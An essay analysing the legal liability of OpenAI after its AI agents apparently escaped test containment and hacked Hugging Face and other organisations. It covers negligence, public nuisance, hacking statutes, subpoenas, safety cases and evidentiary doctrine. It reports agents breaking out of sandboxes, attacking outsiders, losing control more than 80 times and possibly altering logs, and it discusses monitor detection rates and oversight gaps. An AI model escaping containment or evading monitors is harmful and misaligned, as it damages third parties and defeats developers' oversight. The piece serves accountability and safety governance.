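"Entirely" may overstate the first allegation, since OpenAI could not have foreseen the particular victim or flaws. But courts do not usually require such specific foresight when they decide whether a defendant breached its duty of care.

The most striking new allegation is that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is hard to use as evidence of P without knowing how many tests there were. Eighty failures in 1,000 runs would be alarming, while 80 in 100 million might not be. The figure also depends on what counts as a loss of control. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by AI agents, so somebody must be using a much wider definition.

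The dates of the losses of control matter more than the total number. Losses before July would strengthen the case that OpenAI had notice. Later ones would be weak evidence that it was careless in July, but they would help the state show that the danger continues.

#### Misleading the public

The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. The claim that these assurances were deceptive does not require proof of negligence, because a statement can mislead people even if the speaker took reasonable care in everything else. But it would depend largely on the same facts. If OpenAI told people that it monitored its models robustly, the missing monitors on the hacking tests would be evidence of both deception and carelessness.

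California is seeking an injunction, the return of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size.

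The state could seek far more money from OpenAI for misleading statements than for what its models did, because a court may count each communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

#### Public nuisance

The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, arguing that its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. The attorney general can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to remove it.

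The defendant's care matters to this claim because the interference must be "unreasonable". California courts weigh the seriousness of the interference against the usefulness of the conduct. If the defendant didn't intend the harm, the courts also generally look for carelessness, recklessness or an abnormally dangerous activity. The state could try to avoid proving carelessness by arguing that the activity was abnormally dangerous, but it would then face the difficulties that Porcaro acknowledged in calling advanced AI ultrahazardous. Otherwise it will have to prove something very like breach of a duty of care.

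OpenAI can reasonably argue that public nuisance is the wrong legal claim. The models attacked a limited number of organisations, each of which could sue separately, and most people on the internet noticed nothing. The state would answer that the nuisance is the continuing practice of running dangerous tests that could reach any connected computer.

Courts disagree about how far to extend this kind of claim. A California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous (*People v. ConAgra*, 2017). Four years later, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to opioid marketing, partly because it did not want judges to take over the regulation of products. OpenAI could make the same objection in California, where the legislature passed SB 53 but chose not to regulate containment directly. The lead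 paint decision is more relevant in a California court, but lead was already in people's houses, whereas most of the harm the state fears from OpenAI has not happened.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. The company also cited its technical report, the outside investigation and its stronger safeguards. Pointing to other developers is an argument from custom, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can be careless. The argument might still help OpenAI resist an order that would put it at a disadvantage against competitors doing the same thing.

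The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, mentions no ruling. News reports up to that date do not mention one in LASST's case either.

### Why criminal hacking laws fit badly

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that if a person had done what OpenAI's models did, the conduct would probably fall within the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. But the act punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its models to attack Hugging Face.

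Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the companies' conduct intentional, and that it would be hard to attribute a model's own intentions to its developer. Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. In the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, however, recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without permission, so reckless containment alone would not be enough.

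British law has the same gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be a crime. A more serious offence in the same statute covers reckless damage, but only if the defendant knew that the conduct causing it was unauthorised.

FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. That seems a sensible use of criminal law while the facts are this new. It could change if a developer knew its models were inside somebody's network and let them carry on, because staff would then have made a decision about that particular victim.

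The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue for compensation, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers both a badly trained model and a badly built sandbox. If that argument succeeded, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI broke in on purpose, or rely on state law instead.

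## What proof a court or regulator could ask for

Anyone trying to show that a developer was careless needs records, and the developer holds most of them. A court can order the developer to hand over only records that already exist, but a regulator can require records before a test begins.

### Six records

Proving that the developer had a duty of care requires no special record, because the duty follows from the risk that the test creates. Proof of the other elements of negligence depends heavily on the records the developer kept.

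| Record | What it helps to prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement of the abilities the developer assumed the model had | Foreseeability: what the developer was preparing for | The developer may have assumed too little, so that its sandbox would pass |
| Capability tests behind that statement | Foreseeability, and the size of P | The tests may cover an older version, or give the model less time than the real runs |
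| Results from an independent red team | Breach: whether the barriers were strong enough | The attackers may have been weaker than the model, or had no access to the part that later failed |
| Log of near misses, and who decided what | Breach: what the developer knew and how it responded | An empty log may mean that nobody looked |
| Proof that someone could stop the run | Breach and causation: whether staff could have prevented the harm | A rehearsed drill is easier than a real emergency |
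| Network logs and transcripts | Causation and harm: what the model did, and to whom | The model may have altered them, or a search may miss the runs that matter |

The written statement works like a design basis threat that the developer sets for itself. It is most useful when compared with the results of capability tests. If the developer assumed in the statement that the model cannot find unknown flaws, but a test two weeks earlier showed it finding three, the claimant would hardly need an expert to show that the assumption was wrong.

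In OpenAI's case, the most valuable record would probably be the log of near misses. If it showed who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had read about the warnings in May and June, it would settle much of the argument about breach of duty.

Network logs are stronger evidence if the developer stores them where the model cannot access them. Transcripts contain the model's written reasoning, which is weak evidence of why it acted.

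Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts also examine how an AI system operates, treating its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, and then trace responsibility back to the people involved. This could help when the developer has little documentation. But several of the summer's failures lay in how staff handled an alert or what a contractor understood, and examining the system alone would not reveal those.

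### What the states have demanded from OpenAI

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, asking it to preserve eleven kinds of material, including records of earlier intrusions, internal reviews and any recommendation for more human monitoring (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They warned of sanctions for losing or destroying evidence, known as spoliation. They were relying mostly on press reports, including one that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. Dated system logs could quickly confirm or refute that report.

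Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes sixteen requests, including one for a detailed description of every safety measure OpenAI applied to the tests. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when and why. If OpenAI withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the document's author, date and subject.

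The subpoena also demands the name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that this request has no date limit. The answer could be excellent evidence of what the company knew. It could also make engineers hesitate to put concerns in writing, even though the earlier letter demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Asking for the concerns first, and for names only where a particular warning matters, would get most of the evidence and be less likely to discourage engineers from recording their concerns.

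California served its own subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's subpoena came a year after the state approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. An injured company may not get to see what the states collect, because investigators often keep such material confidential.

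The general duty to preserve evidence starts when a party should expect a lawsuit. *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) concerned surveillance video that a school's system had erased automatically, and a California appeals court held that the duty begins once litigation is probable. OpenAI's duty presumably began no later than 20 or 21 July, when it connected its models with the attack. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets a judge tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them.

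Before that point a company can usually delete old files on its normal schedule, which is a serious gap. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later because it still had the transcripts. A developer that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have had none to check, and no court would have punished it for deleting them. A regulator could close the gap by requiring developers to keep the records of any hacking test for a minimum period, perhaps two years.

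### Safety cases

A safety case connects six separate records that can each look satisfactory without showing that the test was safe. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, the evidence behind each step, and the assumptions the evidence depends on. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people in 1988.

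Suppose a developer plans a 60-hour hacking exercise and claims that the chance of the model harming an outsider is below 1 in 1,000.

| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox will probably hold | A red team made 300 attempts of 60 hours each and never got out | The red team was as capable as the model |
| If it fails, a monitor will notice in time | The monitor caught 96 of 100 staged escapes | Real escapes resemble the staged ones |
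| Staff will then stop the run before anyone is harmed | In a drill, staff stopped a run in nine minutes | Someone who can stop the run is always on duty |

After 300 attempts without an escape, the developer can be fairly confident that the sandbox fails at most about 1 time in 100. The monitor misses 4 escapes in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance of harm of about 1 in 2,500, which is well within the developer's claim.

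But the exercise starts at six o'clock on Friday evening, and the staff who can stop it work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, so nobody will be there to act on the monitor's alarm. That puts the chance of harm back up to about 1 in 100, ten times the limit the developer claimed.

The evidence is still accurate, since the red team did fail 300 times and the drill, held on a Tuesday morning, did take nine minutes. A reviewer who checked only that evidence would approve the test, but comparing the last assumption with the staff rota would reveal the problem in a few minutes. The developer could easily fix it by putting someone on call or letting the alarm stop the run automatically.

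Writing the assumption down also makes it easier to judge afterwards whether the developer took reasonable care. If the model escapes on Saturday and causes damage on Sunday, the injured company could prove breach with little more than the safety case and the staff rota. Without the written assumption, the developer could say it had never relied on weekend staff.

A false assumption about the red team would be worse, because nobody could calculate a corrected figure. If the model is much better at escaping than the red team was, the team's 300 failed attempts are evidence only that the containment can hold a weaker model.

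### When the developer writes its own case

One objection is that a developer who wants the test to go ahead will write whatever argument supports it. This has happened elsewhere. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors. The people who worked on it had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they had left more than 40% of the identified hazards open.

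For independent review to help, the reviewer needs enough time and access to test the assumptions, and an incentive to find false ones. The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to act as independent adviser on the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the work without checking it properly.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins is a useful model for the access a court or regulator could ask for. According to Anthropic, the agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The wider period matters a great deal to a court interested in warnings, since OpenAI's limits on Wijk and colleagues had excluded the events of May. METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and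 interviews with key employees. That method is a reasonable way to check an argument, but it depends more on what the company chooses to hand over.

Developers grant all of this access voluntarily, and the evaluators know that a developer can decline to renew it. Ramakrishnan notes that former staff of the leading developers founded many of these evaluation organisations, and suspects that many still own shares in their old employers. A regulator that could demand access and paid the reviewers itself would remove much of the difficulty. In a lawsuit, a judge can appoint a neutral expert.

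Reading the evidence is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A small business could not afford that if a model broke into its database. This is another reason to require short records made at the time, such as a log of decisions, rather than rely entirely on a search through millions of pages.

### Expert witnesses

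Judges decide whether jurors may hear an expert. In federal courts, the main test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other specialists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

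The two suits against OpenAI are in a California court, where judges must check that the material an expert relies on reasonably supports the expert's conclusion. The leading decision is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants, whose best annual profit was about $100,000, sued over a failed clinical trial. Its expert estimated lost profits of $200 million to more than $1 billion by comparing the company with the largest companies in the industry. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had properly excluded the estimate as speculation.

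Estimates of P could easily fail under either test. An expert who says that a sandbox had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, because a different sandbox contained an older model, is reasoning much like the expert in *Sargon*. An expert who says only that the chance was above 1%, and relies on red-team results for the same sandbox, has a much easier claim to defend. California also generally requires specialists to have accepted a new scientific technique before a jury hears about it. This could exclude newer methods such as resampling, which few specialists outside the developers have used on an incident.

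Claimants may struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that most people who understand these systems work for the developers, have worked for them, or depend on them for access. The judge might then hear a confident witness for the defence and nobody of similar standing for the claimant.

### Secrets

A developer will object that its logs and training methods are trade secrets. Courts usually handle this objection with a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers and experts read a document but not publish it. Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code goes further and lets a party withhold a trade secret, unless that would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), the court let a tyre company withhold its rubber formulas because the claimants' expert had not explained why the case required them.

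A claimant should ask for specific records and explain why it needs each one. The near-miss log and the staff rota reveal little that a competitor could use. Records of how the developer trained the model are much more sensitive, and often less relevant to whether anyone was watching the test.

Under a protective order, the judge makes the final decision on what stays secret, whereas in a voluntary investigation the company usually does. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, let them publish only thirty, and they had to paraphrase others. Those limits may be reasonable for a public report, but a jury deciding what a monitor could have noticed should see the original words. Courts also have a good reason to seal any description of how a barrier failed, since it might help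 someone else get through a similar one.

Companies sometimes also claim legal privilege over investigations that their lawyers commission. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. In litigation over a 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even if nobody had sued. A developer that follows good practice and routinely investigates every escape may therefore make its reports easier for claimants to obtain.

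### When the escape is the evidence

If the records are missing or nobody can explain them, a court might still infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street, who could not say what the staff had done wrong. The court held that he did not have to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows when people take care, and the owner was free to offer an explanation. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

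California courts apply res ipsa loquitur when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the claimant did not contribute to it. The defendant must then produce some evidence that it was careful or that something else caused the accident. If it does, the claimant still has to persuade the jury that the defendant was negligent, and the jury may weigh the accident along with the other evidence.

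Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for AI, which would send a case to the jury when a model does something like a serious crime. The jury could still find for either side. Ramakrishnan suggests that violating a clear expectation of safety could also count as a malfunction.

Exclusive control plays little part in Ramakrishnan's account, which also covers released models. It is more useful when a model escapes from an internal test, where the developer supplied the model, the task and the computer, and no customer was involved. Using a contractor as the evaluator complicates the argument but doesn't defeat it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which doctor or nurse was responsible. The California Supreme Court required all of them to explain themselves, and a court could treat a developer and its evaluator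 the same way.

One objection to letting claimants win without proving fault is that they have less reason to investigate a company's conduct, so the public learns less about it. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Claimants still have a reason to investigate, because proof of outrageous conduct can bring punitive damages.

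The harder question is whether an escape, like a falling barrel, is itself evidence of carelessness. Suppose 20 out of 100 test programmes have careless containment, and the chance of an escape is 30% in a careless programme and 2% in a careful one. On average, there will be 6 escapes from careless programmes and 1.6 from careful ones. About 79% of escapes would then come from careless programmes, so an escape would be good evidence of breach.

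Now suppose the models become much stronger. Careless programmes have escapes 60% of the time and careful ones 15%. That gives 12 escapes of each kind, and an escape by itself tells the jury no more than a coin toss would. The doctrine therefore becomes weaker as models improve, unless the claimant argues that nobody should have run such a model in such a sandbox. (These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones.)

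Some facts are stronger evidence of negligence than the escape itself. If everyone believed a test was offline but it had an ordinary internet connection, that alone is almost enough to infer negligence. The same is true if a model attacked strangers for two days without anyone at the developer noticing. An unknown flaw that staff caught within ten minutes is much weaker evidence, and may even suggest that the developer was careful.

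An escape that injures an outsider should be enough to require the developer to produce its records. The burden is small for a developer that kept them, and the injured company has no other way to learn what happened. The escape alone should not require the developer to prove that it was careful. Under that stronger rule, which Ramakrishnan also considers, a developer with average evidence would lose half the time on the second set of figures, despite having done nothing wrong.

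The burden of proof should shift to the developer if its own failure is the reason nobody knows what happened. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Nobody saw the accident. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A monitor would likewise provide evidence of what an AI system did, so a developer that carelessly ran a hacking test without one could fairly have to prove that monitoring would have made no difference.

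### Judging the decision after the harm

Once people know that something went wrong, they tend to think it was always likely. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding before any flood, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for leaving it out. Warning them about hindsight did not reduce this effect.

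It is easy to make the same mistake about an escape, because a transcript seems full of warnings once the reader knows it ended in a break-in. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and discusses how companies should document their risk controls.

A record made before the test is probably the best protection. It shows what the developer knew, what other dangers it was concerned about, and what chance of an escape it had estimated. An expert could review the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without learning how the test ended. This would be hard to arrange for the attack on Hugging Face, because any suitable expert has heard of it. The record should go to an outsider, such as a regulator or an auditor, before the test begins, so that nobody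 can change it later. A version revised after the escape is much less useful, and the rule on later repairs may keep it from the jury.

Careful records can also count against a developer. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A developer that writes "1 in 1,000, acceptable" in its file could expect the plaintiff's lawyers to show those words to the jury. Judges can reduce this risk by explaining that Hand's formula calls for that comparison. The risk should also be smaller for most escapes so far, because the developer would have been weighing a stranger's data and repair bills rather than deaths.
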